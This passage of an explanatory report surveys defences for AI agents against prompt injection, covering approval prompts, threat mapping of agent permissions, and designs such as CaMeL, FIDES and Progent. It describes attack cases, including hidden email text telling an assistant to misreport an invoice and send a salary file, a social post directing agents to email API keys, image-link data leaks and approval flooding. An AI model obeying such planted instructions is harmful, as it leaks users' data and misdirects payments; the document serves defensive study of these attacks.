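The description has to come from trusted code, which runs outside the agent's control and reads the actual call. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a gateway on a separate machine writes the approval card from the call's arguments and puts the agent's own explanation in a box marked untrusted. They tested the blind-copy attack on 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description but refused it when they saw the gateway's card. Across a wider set of tests, the card raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of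 harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how many people would read the line naming the second recipient.

Trusted code can also miss violations. Hossain's monitor, which records where each file's contents came from, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, the user would have seen a screen that looked accurate but omitted the crucial fact. When the monitor lacks evidence, the screen should show that evidence is missing rather than imply that the action is safe.

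Designers should reserve prompts for actions with serious consequences, and they have to choose those actions themselves. Leaving the choice to users may not reduce the number of prompts much, because Yan's participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. The system also has to stop an agent from wearing the user down with repeated requests. Kodathala and colleagues could test seven agent platforms for this protection, and none limited the number of requests within a run. Their own gateway merges duplicate requests, caps pending ones and locks the agent out after repeated refusals, but flooding a simulated human approver with requests still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

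### Approving a tool or an exact call

A user can read an accurate screen, make the right decision, and still lose data if the agent can use the approval for a different action. European payment rules deal with this by tying the code that authorises a remote payment to its amount and payee, so changing either invalidates the code. Many agent platforms have no equivalent. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this on eight platforms, and on four of them the action could change after the user had approved it.

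*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses two examples to show how much the difference matters. Alice's agent reads an email, asks her to approve a reply, *r*, and sends it. The agent's memory also holds private data, *s*, that the task never requires it to send.

In Tool Approval, Alice's consent permits the next use of the Send tool, whatever its arguments. The attacker's email contains an instruction to send the private data. The model follows it after Alice has approved her reply *r* but before the agent has sent it. Because the approval is still unused, the monitor allows Send(*s*), and the attacker receives the data. That call uses up the approval, so the monitor then blocks Alice's real reply.

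In Call Approval, Alice's consent covers only Send(*r*), so the monitor blocks the substitute, Send(*s*), unless *s* is identical to *r*. It still allows the real reply afterwards.

A small leak remains. If *s* and *r* are identical, the injected call succeeds and the attacker receives the reply one step early. An attacker who can time the messages therefore learns whether the private data matches the reply. This single yes-or-no fact matters most when the data has few possible values.

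Dongol has machine-checked proofs of both verdicts. The test is whether an injection makes an agent disclose anything that its normal task could not. The proofs apply to agents that follow a plan fixed before any untrusted text arrives, so they don't cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the mail agent described earlier. They also don't cover injections that do damage without leaking data.

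Users who approve an exact call may also not know what it will trigger. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes approved commands that run unaltered but do something the user never saw. For example, a Git repository can contain a script that runs automatically before each commit. A user who approves the commit also triggers the script, which doesn't appear in the command. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) distinguishes whether the right command ran from whether the user's approval covered its further effects. An approval screen built from the command alone doesn't contain enough information to establish the latter.

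*Approval Laundering* also covers approvals that carry over into a later session or pass to a subagent, which is an agent started by another agent. An approval should therefore expire, work only once, and name the agent that may use it. These limits don't help if the user approves the wrong action.

### What people know that no policy records

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because they know things that no prompt or policy contains. A user who asks an agent to "fix this bug" hasn't said which files are off limits. In the earlier subscription example, the finance manager may already be planning to cancel next month. A better model couldn't work this out because it has no access to the information. They cite research in which letting agents ask clarifying questions improved task success by up to 74%.

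This is a good argument for asking people what they want, but a weaker one for asking them to approve each action. Wang and colleagues credit runtime approval with a strong security guarantee because every sensitive action needs consent, but the user studies show how often people consent to actions they should refuse. The wide adoption of approval prompts, which Wang and colleagues also treat as validation, shows that companies find them practical to ship, not that they stop attacks.

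People can also state their intentions before the agent starts work. In Yan's study, the few "never" rules that participants wrote blocked all 31 overreaching actions they covered, without anyone having to be alert at the time.

Still, the experiments probably underestimate the value of approval. Hossain's participants enforced a restriction that the researchers had written, so they had no private knowledge to contribute. Yan counted an action as overreach if it went beyond the assigned task, but a person who approves a call to the airport may want the call. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) also provides some evidence that supervision helps. Participants completed eight web tasks alone and eight while overseeing an agent, on sites that included manipulative designs. Hossain and colleagues report that oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but narrowed their attention and required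 more mental effort.

### When a fixed limit has to replace approval

Consider again the payment agent facing 10,000 hostile messages a year, which at a 0.1% failure rate would propose about ten fraudulent payments. If the person approving them did as well as the best group in Hossain's study, 24.2% would get through, or between two and three payments a year. With independent decisions, the chance of at least one would be

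1 − (1 − 0.242)^10 ≈ 94%.

The company in that example would accept a 1% chance. Approval removes about three-quarters of the fraud, but the remaining chance is still well above 1%.

Approval is useful when the right answer depends on what the user wants, the user can understand the action's effect, requests are infrequent, and the company could tolerate a wrong decision. For example, it is reasonable to ask a user to choose between two suppliers' quotes, or to approve sending an ordinary document to a new contact if the screen shows the real recipient and attachment.

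A fixed limit has to replace user approval when one wrong approval would be intolerable, or when the user can't judge the request or may have been deceived about it. A fixed limit is also better when the answer would always be no. No routine task requires an agent to post cloud keys to an unknown address, so the system should block that without letting the user approve it. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions instead of informing a reviewer, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of legitimate work. That test used different cases from the user study, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

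User approval and fixed limits can work together. In Google's purchasing example, the user decides on mid-priced orders and the agent can't make any purchase above $500, which caps the loss if the user approves a bad order. But the cap has to apply to total spending as well as to each purchase. Otherwise a hijacked agent could split a $2,000 order into five of $400, and a tired user might approve all five.

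## Mapping what a compromised agent could do

Models sometimes obey hostile text and people sometimes approve harmful requests, so a designer needs to know how much damage could follow. Vercel's *Building secure AI agents*, a short guide from a web-hosting company, suggests a starting question. If an attacker controlled everything the model reads, and the model did exactly what the attacker wrote, what could it do? A designer can answer this by making a map in five steps:

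1. List the agent's inputs and who can write to each.
2. List the data it can read, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
3. Trace each path from an untrusted input to a harm.
4. Mark the independent boundary on that path, if there is one.
5. Name what the boundary has to trust.

### Inputs and who can write them

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) sorts a mail agent's retrieval tools by who controls the content. Contacts and drafts count as trusted because the mail client manages them, while messages and attachments count as untrusted because outsiders can send them. This is a good first pass, but trusted locations can also hold text from outsiders. If the client saves new senders as contacts automatically, a stranger can choose the name on the contact. A draft that the agent wrote after reading a hostile email may repeat part of it. The list of tools should therefore record where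 the text they retrieve originally came from.

AWS's *Design principles* treat memory, tool results and messages from other agents as untrusted, along with whatever users type. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) adds the case of an attacker who takes over a service the agent relies on, such as its email account, and sends instructions through a channel that looks legitimate. For each input, the designer should note who normally writes to it and who could write to it if one account or supplier were compromised.

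### Data, actions and destinations

The data list should cover everything the agent's tools and credentials can open, including data its task never needs. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns that attackers can activate dormant permissions. Vercel describes an analytics tool that takes a customer's ID as an argument. A hijacked model can supply any ID and read another customer's figures. If the developer's code fixes the ID when it creates the tool, other customers' data can be left off the list.

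The map needs a separate line for each action, because one service can offer several. OpenAI points out that searching support tickets, changing them and administering the ticket system carry different risks.

Destinations are the hardest to list completely, because data can leave through features that people don't think of as ways to send it. Vercel notes that if an application displays the model's output as formatted text, an attacker can have the model include an image whose web address contains private data. The browser sends that data out when it loads the image. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes a similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork. The agent could email the user's own inbox without approval, and those emails could contain external images that leaked data when the user opened the messages. The user's own inbox therefore belongs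 on the list of destinations.

### Paths and boundaries

A path can lead to harm even if every tool on it is legitimate. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) describes a user who asks an agent for the latest social media posts about a conference. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant reading it to run a "routine diagnostic" by opening a local settings file and emailing the contents to an outside address. The file holds API keys. The agent uses one tool to fetch posts, another to read the file and a third to send the email, and all three work as their developers intended.

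Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 public MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They found that 8.7% of the tools and 27.2% of the servers could enable such an attack. These figures describe the tools and servers available in 2025, but they don't measure how many working agents combine the tools dangerously, which depends on what each user has connected.

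Reviewing tools one at a time will miss these combinations. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 MCP servers, and in one of its case studies, content fetched from outside reached a dangerous operation several steps later. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend drawing the paths as a graph. Each node is a stage of the agent's work or a state of the system, and each link is labelled with the attacker's technique and what it requires. In an ordinary agent, where everything shares one context, any input can influence any later tool call, so six untrusted inputs and five harmful actions give 30 possible paths. Many of these will share a boundary and can be mapped as a group.

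The fourth step is to find that boundary. In OpenAI's example, a coding agent reads text in a repository instructing it to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. A repository policy that blocks the change is an independent boundary, unlike an instruction in the agent's prompt. If nothing outside the model stands between the input and the harm, the map should list the boundary as "none".

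The repository policy depends on the service that hosts the code, the policy's settings and everyone who can edit them. If the agent holds a credential that can edit the settings, it can use that credential to remove the policy's limits. Dehghantanha and Homayoun put the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, yet they also call the model an untrusted code generator whose output needs checking. The second view is the useful one for this step, because a limit that holds only when the model works as intended is not independent of the model.

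### Three measures of reach

OpenAI defines three measures to summarise a map. The reachable surface is the data and systems open to the agent, what it can do with them and where it can send things. The effective blast radius is the harm that the enforced controls would still allow. The maximum completed effect is the most serious result the agent could bring about before an independent person or system has to make a new decision.

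A hypothetical refund agent shows how they differ. It can issue refunds from an account holding $200,000. The payment service lets it refund up to $2,000 a day without approval and refers anything above that to a supervisor. The supervisor also reads the log once a week and can switch the agent off.

- The reachable surface includes the full $200,000.
- The maximum completed effect is $14,000, or seven days of refunds at the limit before the supervisor reads the log.
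- The effective blast radius is that $14,000 plus any larger refunds that the supervisor might wrongly approve.

Without the weekly review, the daily limit would only slow the loss, and a hijacked agent could empty the account in 100 days.

A control that limits one kind of harm may not limit another. In OpenAI's example, an agent reads customer cases and drafts replies that a person must approve. Approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them through another permitted route.

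Other papers call OpenAI's "reach" the "blast radius". *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* uses the term for the records, accounts or dollars within an action's scope. *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions* (2025) describes methods that count every resource a user or program can access in a graph of permissions. This count measures the reachable surface well, but it can overstate the remaining harm if it leaves out spending limits and approvals.

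### Two quick tests

Tracing every path takes time, but two rules of thumb identify many dangerous designs in a few minutes. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. A mail agent typically has all three. Removing any one blocks the theft, and Willison thinks external communication is generally the easiest to remove. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal accounts in June 2026, restricts outbound requests for this reason. It doesn't stop an injection from distorting the answer the user reads.

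The trifecta covers only data theft, which Willison described in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security* (2025) as the injection risk he had seen demonstrated most often. For example, an agent that tidies a shared folder might read files that outsiders upload and be able to delete anything in the folder, but have no way to send data out. It would pass the trifecta test, but a hostile file could still make it delete everything in the folder.

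Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously, and needs at least human approval or another reliable check. The folder agent has all three if the designer counts the folder as sensitive.

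Much depends on that proviso. Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison, who otherwise liked the rule, objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with [A] and [C] could still do harm without touching private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any system that matters, so an agent without [B] could change things only somewhere like a tight sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it requires the designer to recognise every system that matters. A designer might easily decide that an agent posting to the company's public account can't access anything sensitive, because everything there is already public.

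The Rule of Two also doesn't cover harm that happens without an attacker. One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can change production systems with little human involvement. It satisfies the rule because filters keep untrusted data out of its context, but a mistaken command from it could still delete a production database. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the rule does not address. Neither test covers a stolen key, because a thief can use the key without going through the agent.

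### An invented invoice agent

This example and its figures are made up. A company's invoice agent reads 2,000 emails a month at an address that anyone can write to, and it can reply. It searches 40,000 stored documents, including contracts and past invoices. It can pay anyone from an account that holds $500,000, with no limit or approval. Its API key gives access to both the payment service and the document store, is valid for 90 days, and is stored in a settings file that the agent can read. Another firm's MCP server converts PDF invoices to text, and a remote provider runs the model. Every 30 days a clerk reads the bank statement and, if nothing looks wrong, refills the account to $500,000.

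The emails are untrusted, and so are many of the documents, because they arrived as attachments from suppliers. A malicious invoice filed in March could redirect the agent when the agent reads it in June. The agent could also send data out through payments. If the payment service accepts a free-text reference, the agent could pay a stranger one cent and put a contract's terms in the reference, so blocking outgoing email would not prevent every leak.

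The agent has all the properties in both quick tests. The table shows how much the company could lose, which the tests don't. Each of the first five rows assumes that one thing has failed just after a refill, and the last two rows combine failures.

| Failure | How the harm happens | Largest completed effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile email | The agent follows a stranger's instructions | $500,000 paid to the attacker and all 40,000 documents disclosed |
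| Model mistake | The agent misreads amounts or pays invoices repeatedly | $500,000 paid wrongly, mostly to real suppliers who may return it |
| Compromised tool | The PDF converter substitutes bank details or adds instructions | $500,000 paid to the attacker and all 40,000 documents disclosed |
| Stolen key | The thief calls the payment service and document store directly | $500,000 taken and all 40,000 documents copied |
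| Compromised provider | The attacker chooses the model's outputs and reads its context | $500,000 paid to the attacker and all 40,000 documents read at the provider |
| Hostile email, then stolen key | The agent emails its key to the attacker | The same losses, plus access to new documents for up to 90 days, even with the agent switched off |
| Stolen key, and the clerk misses the theft | The clerk refills the emptied account twice | $1.5 million taken and all 40,000 documents copied |

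The loss reaches $1.5 million if the thief takes the key on the day it is issued and empties the account that day, then again on day 30 and day 60. If only one thing fails, the loss stops at $500,000, because the clerk sees the empty account and doesn't refill it. Nothing protects the documents, and the clerk's check is the only independent boundary on any payment path. That check works only if the bank statement is accurate and the clerk reads it.

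A lost decimal point could empty the account by turning an invoice for $4,950.00 into a payment of $495,000. A compromised provider can have the harness fetch documents one after another. The harness sends each one to the provider as ordinary context, so a filter on outgoing email would never catch them.

The money at risk is the same in all five single-failure rows because the account balance is the only limit on what the agent can pay. The company could reduce the amount at risk in every row by keeping less in the account. A payment limit in the harness would help in four of the rows, but not in the fifth, because a thief with the key doesn't go through the harness. A limit enforced by the payment service would help in all five, as long as the agent's key can't change it. OpenAI's general advice is to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

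### Controls that fail together

Suppose the company adds two checks to the harness, one that rejects unknown payees and another that rejects large payments. If each misses one fraudulent payment in 100, and the misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in 10,000. But now suppose that one fraudulent payment in 200 comes from someone with a stolen key, who bypasses the harness altogether. The share that gets past both checks becomes

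0.005 + 0.995 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.51%,

about 50 times as high. Adding a third check to the harness would barely change this, because nearly all of the remaining fraud avoids the harness.

Controls that look separate can still share a component. Two programs on separate machines may read the same supplier list, so one false entry defeats both. A second model that reviews the first one's payments may come from the same provider. A clerk who relies on the agent's summary of an invoice can be misled by whatever misled the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about an agent's progress notes, which come from a context that may already be wrong. It recommends checking that a step is complete at the place where its effect happened, such as through a tool response or an independent check of the system's state. For a payment, that would be the bank's record.

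The fifth mapping step makes shared components easier to find. If the same component appears in the trusted lists of two boundaries, its failure can disable both, though they may still be independent with respect to other failures. For example, the two harness checks help against hostile email, and they are independent there if they don't rely on the same data, but neither protects against a stolen key.

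The failures can also be linked. In the sixth row of the table, the hostile email causes the theft of the key. Multiplying the chance that the email succeeds by the chance of a key theft, as if the two were independent, would greatly understate the chance of both happening.

### Ranking paths without probabilities

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* estimates expected harm as the probability of a harmful action, multiplied by its severity and its blast radius. The probability comes from *h*, the chance that any one step is harmful, by the same formula as for repeated independent attacks, with steps in place of attempts. The trouble is *h*. Harmful actions are rare, so there is little data, and attackers change their methods in ways that make past rates unreliable. The formula does show that longer runs between reviews are riskier, whatever *h* is. With *h* at one in 10,000, the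 chance of a harmful action is about 1% over 100 steps and 2% over 200. (The paper says that risk rises more than in proportion to the number of steps, but its formula gives slightly less than double.)

A designer can still rank paths by three things that the map does show:

- Severity is the largest completed effect, in whatever units matter to the company, such as dollars or the number of people whose data would leak.
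- Reversibility depends on who would have to cooperate to undo the effect, how long that would take, and whether anyone would notice in time. A real supplier may return an overpayment, but nobody can make an attacker forget a contract.
- Exposure is who can start the path and how often they get the chance. Anyone with an email address can try the invoice agent, whereas an attack through its PDF converter first requires control of the converter.

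One path ranks above another, without any need for probabilities, if it is at least as bad on all three counts and worse on at least one. For the invoice agent, hostile email ranks above a compromised converter because the losses are the same but far more people can attempt the email attack. Hostile email also ranks above a model mistake. Both can happen on any of the 2,000 emails, but the money is harder to recover from an attacker and the documents may also leak.

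Other pairs call for judgement. Fewer people can steal the key than can send an email, but a stolen key is harder to contain because it still works after the agent is switched off. When exposure is mostly a guess, it makes sense to give more weight to reversibility, which the company can usually establish by asking its bank or testing its backups. OpenAI's checklist for security teams likewise ranks deployments by what the agent can affect, what it can complete without another decision, and how hard that is to reverse.

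Rough labels are precise enough for this mapping. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) adapts high, medium and low ratings from US government guidance on risk assessment. Its criteria for likelihood include how exposed the deployment is, and its lowest impact rating covers incidents that a rollback or patch can fix immediately. Designers should avoid converting the labels to numbers and multiplying them, because there is no fixed ratio between a "high" and a "low".

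The company can use this ranking to decide which paths to address first, but not whether a $50,000 safeguard is worth buying. Unlike the ranking, that decision depends on probability, which the company may be able to estimate only as a rough range.

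## Keeping retrieved content from authorising actions

Most paths through an agent include the step where a model reads text and then chooses the next action. The rest of the design depends on whether the actions can be fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. If they can, an injected instruction cannot add an action, though it may still corrupt the content of a planned one. If they can't, the system has to track which text influenced each action, and either block or refer to a person any action that hostile content may have shaped.

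### Fixing the plan first

Suppose a worker asks the mail agent to summarise the latest email from Northgate, a supplier, and send Priya in accounts the summary and the amount due. The email's visible text gives the amount as $4,950. Its hidden text contains instructions for any AI assistant to report $9,450 instead and to send the company's salary file to an outside address.

In plan-then-execute, a model sees only the worker's request and the available tools, and writes a plan:

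1. Fetch the latest email from Northgate.
2. Summarise it, including the amount due.
3. Send the summary to Priya's address in the company directory.

The harness stores this plan and carries it out. A model still reads the email at step 2, and it may respond to the hidden text with a request to send the salary file. The harness blocks the request because the plan has no such step. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which, before any step runs, the system also checks the plan against fixed rules, such as limits on where each kind of information may go.

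The false amount still reaches Priya. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) acknowledges this limit with the example of an agent told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says. In code-then-execute, the planner writes a short program instead of a list of steps. The program can loop over messages or branch on a result, so this approach suits more tasks, but bad data can still change what a message says.

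Fixing the plan in advance doesn't help when the hostile instruction is in the user's own request, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise, because the planner would include the theft in the plan. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* suggests removing the user's prompt from the context after the agent has used it to choose a tool call. This prevents the prompt from influencing the reply, but not the tool call.

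Some requests also can't be planned in advance. If the worker says "do what Northgate asks in its latest email", nobody can list the steps without reading the email. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls such tasks data-dependent. The original Northgate request is data-independent because its steps are the same whatever the email contains.

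### Keeping the text away from the planner

A plan fixed at the start can't adjust if a step fails. The dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, lets planning continue during the task by splitting the work between two models. The planner can call tools but never sees the email. The harness stores the email in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the email and writes the summary, which the harness stores in a second variable. The planner then has the harness send the contents of the second variable to Priya.

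The hidden instruction to send the salary file reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. But that model can still write a false summary or leak whatever it is given. Dongol analyses a case in which the quarantined model receives the user's private notes along with the untrusted text. An injection makes it quote the notes in its answer, which the plan then sends out.

If the worker instead asks the agent to send the summary to the account manager named in the email, the recipient becomes untrusted data. The quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the planner, which has access only to a variable name such as `manager_address`, will use that address.

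CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Its planner writes code from the user's request, and an interpreter runs the code line by line, attaching a tag called a capability to every value. The tag records the value's sources and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their tags. In the altered task, the manager's address has a tag showing that it came from the Northgate email. The interpreter checks a policy before the send call. If the policy requires recipients to come from the user or the company directory, the interpreter stops the call and can ask the worker to confirm the address.

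The tags track data better than they track its influence on decisions. In Dongol's example, a plan sends an outsider a 1 or a 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the tag check. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the outsider learns one bit about the notes. CaMeL has a strict mode designed to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. Dongol leaves this mode to future work.

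Sources disagree about how much CaMeL guarantees. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, credit it with fully enforcing two properties, that actions come from the user's instructions and that data flows only where it is permitted. By "fully" they mean provably. Dongol writes that CaMeL's security has been argued from its design but not proved. CaMeL's own developers demonstrated two side channels against it, according to Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In one, an attacker triggers an error whose occurrence reveals private information. The full rating for data flow therefore seems too generous, although CaMeL still blocks the direct theft that most injections attempt.

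### Labels for trust and confidentiality

FIDES, which Microsoft researchers introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), puts two labels on all data. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is trusted only if every source is trusted (so T ⊔ U = U), and a person may read it only if they may read every source.

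Before each tool call, the harness compares the labels with a policy. Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that cover most practical cases:

- Trusted action: the model chose the call in a context free of untrusted data, and every argument that the designer considers sensitive is trusted.
- Permitted flow: every recipient is allowed to read the data in the call.

An action with serious consequences has to meet the trusted-action policy. A call that only sends data out can meet either one.

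In the original Northgate task, the planner leaves the email in a variable, so its context stays trusted and the message to Priya is allowed. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES also lets the planner open the variable and read the email, which data-dependent tasks require. The context then becomes untrusted for the rest of the task. If the planner follows the hidden instructions and tries to send the salary file to the outside address, the call fails both policies, because the context is untrusted and the recipient isn't on the file's list of readers.

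All of this depends on correct labels, so whoever assigns them belongs in the trusted computing base. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. Defaulting to untrusted would be safer, including for the contacts and drafts described earlier that may contain outsiders' text.

### What hostile content can still do

The table shows what the hidden text can achieve under each design. The middle column uses the altered task, in which the email names the recipient.

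| Design | Send the salary file to an outsider | Redirect the summary to an outsider | Report $9,450 instead of $4,950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Plan-then-execute | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Dual-model pattern | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| CaMeL or FIDES, if recipients must be trusted | Blocked | Blocked or referred to the user | Possible |

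No design blocks the false amount, because a summary of an untrusted email is supposed to contain untrusted data. If the agent were paying the invoice instead of summarising it, the designer could require the amount to be trusted, and the harness would stop the payment. The correct amount would then have to come from somewhere else, and a purchase order that the company wrote before the invoice arrived is a better source than a worker who has nothing to check the agent's summary against.

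Hostile text can also skew a judgement without containing any instruction. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that reviews scientific papers and reads, in one of them, that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field. The agent gives it a better review, and every tool call is authorised. They define judgement integrity as the requirement that

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where q is the user's request, d is the data the agent has to read, J is its decision and δ is any added text that would not change the correct answer. None of the systems they assessed guarantees this. The condition is also hard to check in practice, because it presupposes a correct answer to compare with. For the amount on an invoice there is one, but for the best of five job candidates there may not be. A company that uses an agent for such judgements can limit their effect by having a person read the original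 documents before a decision that matters.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Defining what a secure agent should never disclose is hard. If nothing an outsider receives may depend on private data, an assistant cannot answer a meeting request with the user's availability. The alternative is to specify what each task may release, which is laborious.

In November 2026 Dongol proposed a criterion called relative security, which is the test behind the earlier verdicts on tool approval and call approval. It compares the agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. An injection causes a leak, and the agent fails the test, if the injection lets an attacker tell apart two possible values of the user's private data that no input to the reference agent would let the attacker tell apart.

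Suppose an email that is not a meeting request tells the assistant to send the user's calendar, and the assistant sends it. The assistant still meets the criterion, because the attacker could have got the same calendar by asking for a meeting. It fails if the injection also extracts a password reset code, because no legitimate run of the task sends that code.

The criterion can be lenient about how much information leaks. For example, an agent's task might be to tell a sender whether their guess at a secret number is right or wrong. An injection that extracts the whole number would pass, because a suitable guess can distinguish any two numbers, even though each honest exchange reveals only one bit. It would fail a stricter version that Dongol also defines, in which the input to the reference agent can't be chosen to fit the secret.

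The fence theorem gives a design that always meets the criterion, including the stricter version. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could call. The agent is then relatively secure regardless of its plan, what the hostile text contains or which instructions the model obeys. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of outgoing messages but not their timing.

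Revocation has to come before the first untrusted read because the model may act on an injected instruction at any moment after reading it. Dongol compares three times at which to revoke an agent's Send tool. If the agent reads a hostile email and then a secret before losing the tool, an injection can make it send the secret. If revocation comes between the email and the secret, that secret is safe, but the injection can still make the agent send whatever its memory already held, such as data from an earlier session. Revocation before the email prevents both leaks. A monitor can do this automatically if it withholds the email from the model until the revocation has taken effect.

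The fence prevents an agent from completing some tasks. An agent that reads the Northgate email and shows the worker a summary is unaffected, but one that then has to send the summary to Priya can't finish. Relative security doesn't measure that failure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and fails too. Even an agent that isn't allowed to do anything passes, so a designer has to test task completion separately. If the agent has to send something after reading, one option is to require approval of the exact call. An agent that handles one email after another can get its tools back between emails, but only in a fresh session that doesn't contain the earlier text.

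The theorem has the same two gaps as the approval verdicts: injections that do damage without leaking data, and agents whose model chooses every call. Without a fixed plan, there is no reference agent to compare such an agent with, which rules out most coding agents. The theorem also leaves out:

- Tools whose replies depend on the call, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.
- Injected programs, as opposed to single calls, unless the fence also covers reads and the system discards whatever the program writes.
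- Models that decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's responses.
- Mistakes by the planner, hostile tool descriptions and groups of agents working together.

A proof assistant (software that verifies each step of a proof) has checked the theorem, but it concerns a formal model and 25 small examples, not products. The failures are probably the most useful results for someone building a real monitor. Besides the late revocations, Dongol shows that a refused request can leak information if the attacker sees the error message. Reading a web page can also leak information, because an attacker who runs the server can see which page the agent chose.

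### How many tasks still get done

These defences block some useful actions as well as attacks. Most measurements of this effect use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security cases in banking, Slack, travel and office work. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* reports a "modest loss in utility" for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues report that such systems reduce task completion by up to 30%.

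Kolluri and colleagues also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because it gives the secured agent no human help but lets the undefended agent act without restriction. Few companies would let an undefended agent take serious actions freely, so in practice it would stop for approval each time. The researchers therefore measure how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, and how many approvals it needs in total on the tasks it completes. An agent with labels needs approval only for calls that fail the policy, while an agent without them needs it for every consequential call.

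The table gives their AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini, a 2025 model. PRUDENTIA, their own system, is built on FIDES, but its planner has access to the policies and can take them into account when planning.

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals needed across completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
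| PRUDENTIA | 59.1% | About 17 |

Using the newer model o4-mini with unlimited approvals, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (19.2 against 36.8).

The number of approvals is a good measure of how much attention a design requires from its users, but it doesn't show whether they decide correctly. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks, and treated the agents as secure on AgentDojo on the assumption that users would stop any malicious call sent to them for approval. The user studies described earlier show how often people approve requests they should refuse. Fewer prompts give users fewer chances to make that mistake, but may not lower their error rate on the prompts that remain.

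PRUDENTIA avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse a whole document. In the paper's example, an email contains a to-do list of ten items. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. Its label then changes to trusted, and the agent carries out all ten. But if the email also contains hidden instructions, one mistaken endorsement authorises those too. Endorsement therefore suits short, plain text that the user can read in full, shown exactly as the model will receive it.

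Kolluri and colleagues measured security on WASP, a set of 84 test cases in which an agent posts a comment or upvotes a post on simulated websites. They counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent at all. Attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. No attacks succeeded against PRUDENTIA, and it needed no approvals. These tasks are close to the ideal case for such a design, since the agent never has to read the untrusted posts to upvote one.

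### Progent and the June 2026 test

CaMeL and FIDES require developers to rebuild the agent around a new planner, but Progent (Shi, He et al., 2025) can be added to an existing agent as a proxy between the model and its tools. A language model reads the user's request and writes a policy listing the permitted tools and argument values. Ordinary code then checks every tool call against the policy. For the Northgate task, the policy might allow reading mail from Northgate and sending one message to Priya. Progent does not track where values came from, so if the policy doesn't restrict the recipient, the agent can send the message to any address, including one supplied by retrieved content.

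Progent's developers reported that it cut the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. Those attacks were fixed in advance, and fixed tests had already made other defences look better than they were. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues of the security company LaunchSafe tried an attack written to target Progent. Progent can widen its policy during a task as the agent learns more, and a language model decides when to do so. The attack text described the malicious action as a harmless step that the user had already authorised, in the hope that this model would permit it.

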